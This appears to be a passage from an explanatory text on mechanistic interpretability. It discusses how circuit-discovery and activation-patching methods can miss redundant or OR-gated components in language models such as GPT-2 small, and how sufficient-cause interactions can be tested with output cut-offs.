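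Mueller argues that a search's speed does not justify missing a few components, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. A search that misses redundant components would then give a distorted picture of what a model represents, as well as an incomplete one. He also considers the objection that the effects of components are matters of degree, so redundant components should still show small effects. Researchers can still miss these components, because they usually keep only those whose effect exceeds some threshold.

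The failure is easy to produce deliberately. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that a single rectifier is enough to build an "or":

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

An OR gate outputs 0 when x and y are both 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. In one paper, none of the three search methods studied found both inputs of such a gate in a small transformer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components is enough to produce a behaviour, but removing any one of them leaves it intact.

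The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output can be incomplete, and there can be more than one. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units A and B both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". The circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does the circuit with only B, so size doesn't decide between them. Intervening on single units rules out both, if we compare each circuit's response with the network's. Setting A to 0 leaves the network's output unchanged but fixes the output of the circuit with only A at 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the other circuit in the same way. Finding a set of interventions that is enough to rule out incomplete circuits in larger networks is an open problem.

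### Patching in both directions to find the gates

Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, advises counting a component as a cause if breaking it (noising) stops the behaviour *or* restoring it (denoising) brings the behaviour back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method for sorting connections, classifying those found only by noising as "and", those found only by denoising as "or", and those found by both as sums.

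The results of their test on GPT-2 small fit these labels. Removing one connection from an "and" gate changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing one from an "or" gate changed it very little. In the indirect-object task, "and" gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and "or" gates almost always joined heads with the same function. This is some of the best evidence that the patterns correspond to something in the model's organisation.

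The number of gates of each kind is less certain because it depends on the search method. One method gave nearly equal numbers of all three kinds, while another gave far more sums. The count also depends on how many connections each search returns. If noising returns many more than denoising, some sums will look like "and" gates. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two searches return about the same number of connections. They acknowledge that the resulting circuits reproduce the model's output no better than existing ones.

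Testing in both directions can still miss a component. Suppose the output requires A and also requires B or C. Corrupting B in the clean run has no effect because C still works, and restoring B in the corrupted run has no effect because A is missing. The interaction is also zero, even though B is part of a sufficient cause. Chen and colleagues' analysis excludes such cases by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output. We could find B by corrupting B and C together, or by restoring A and B together. GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of heads, but testing every pair would still miss three redundant components, and the model has about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads.

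Yavuz limited each group to 12 units to make testing every subset feasible. The selection favoured units that matter individually, so, as Yavuz notes, it may have missed units that work only in combination.

### Is there true overdetermination in language models?

In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when several components had the same effect, their effects would usually add up, in which case testing each component would still detect its effect.

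*All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims to have found two nearly separate subgraphs of GPT-2 that can each identify indirect objects. A search that penalises overlap produced one subgraph with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, with only 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. The paper contrasts this with backup heads, which become active only after damage, and argues that having several mechanisms is a normal feature of the model.

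The reported figures don't quite support that conclusion. If the two subgraphs overdetermined the answer, the model should still succeed without the first. But when the first subgraph's connections were removed, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the thousands of other connections interfere with the second subgraph, much as the heads outside the published circuit pushed towards the wrong name. The search also favoured subgraphs whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains the low accuracy. The experiment shows that each subgraph is sufficient in isolation, but does not establish whether both are sufficient in the intact model, as overdetermination requires.

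### From a positive interaction to a sufficient cause interaction

For a yes-or-no output, the "and" row of the earlier table describes a sufficient cause interaction between the component and its bypass. But most patching experiments measure differences between logits, and a positive interaction in those differences is weaker evidence of synergism.

L10H7, the negative name mover, has a positive interaction of 0.365, but it lowers the output by 1.614 when its bypass is corrupted and by 1.249 when the bypass is clean. The interaction is positive only because the head lowers the output less in the second case. The words "bad" and "awful" in a film review can interact in the same way. The positive value is therefore not evidence that the right answer needs this head.

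The theorem on sufficient cause interactions needs a yes-or-no outcome, so we have to apply a cut-off to the output. A cut-off that gives the required pattern, D11 = 1 and D10 = D01 = 0, exists exactly when Y11 is greater than both Y10 and Y01, whatever the sign of the contrast.

| Y11 | Y10 | Y01 | Y00 | Contrast | Cut-offs that give the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | between 2 and 3 |
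| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | between 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | none |

If neither the component nor the bypass lowers the output when the other is corrupted, a positive contrast guarantees that such a cut-off exists. In that case Y10 + Y01 − Y00 is at least as large as both Y10 and Y01, and a positive contrast means that Y11 is larger still. This is the counterpart of the monotonic test. But the cut-off may not be a useful one. For indirect objects, the natural cut-off is zero, where the right name stops scoring higher than the wrong one. We can check whether the pattern occurs at zero using the four runs on each prompt, which is much better than relying on an average over 1,000 prompts.

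The bypass is everything in the network except the component, so even a clear pattern at the right cut-off shows only that the behaviour needs the component and at least one other thing. Identifying the other thing takes experiments on pairs of components, but a pair can show Ada's pattern even when the two form a single chain. Suppose an earlier head affects the output only by feeding a later one. Corrupting either head, or both, then stops the behaviour. If we hold the later head at its clean value, the earlier one makes no difference and the interaction disappears, as it did for smoking and the gene once we fixed the chemical in the bladder. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend *path patching* for such cases. It lets a change in one component reach only a single later component, and so shows whether the earlier head also influences the output by another route.
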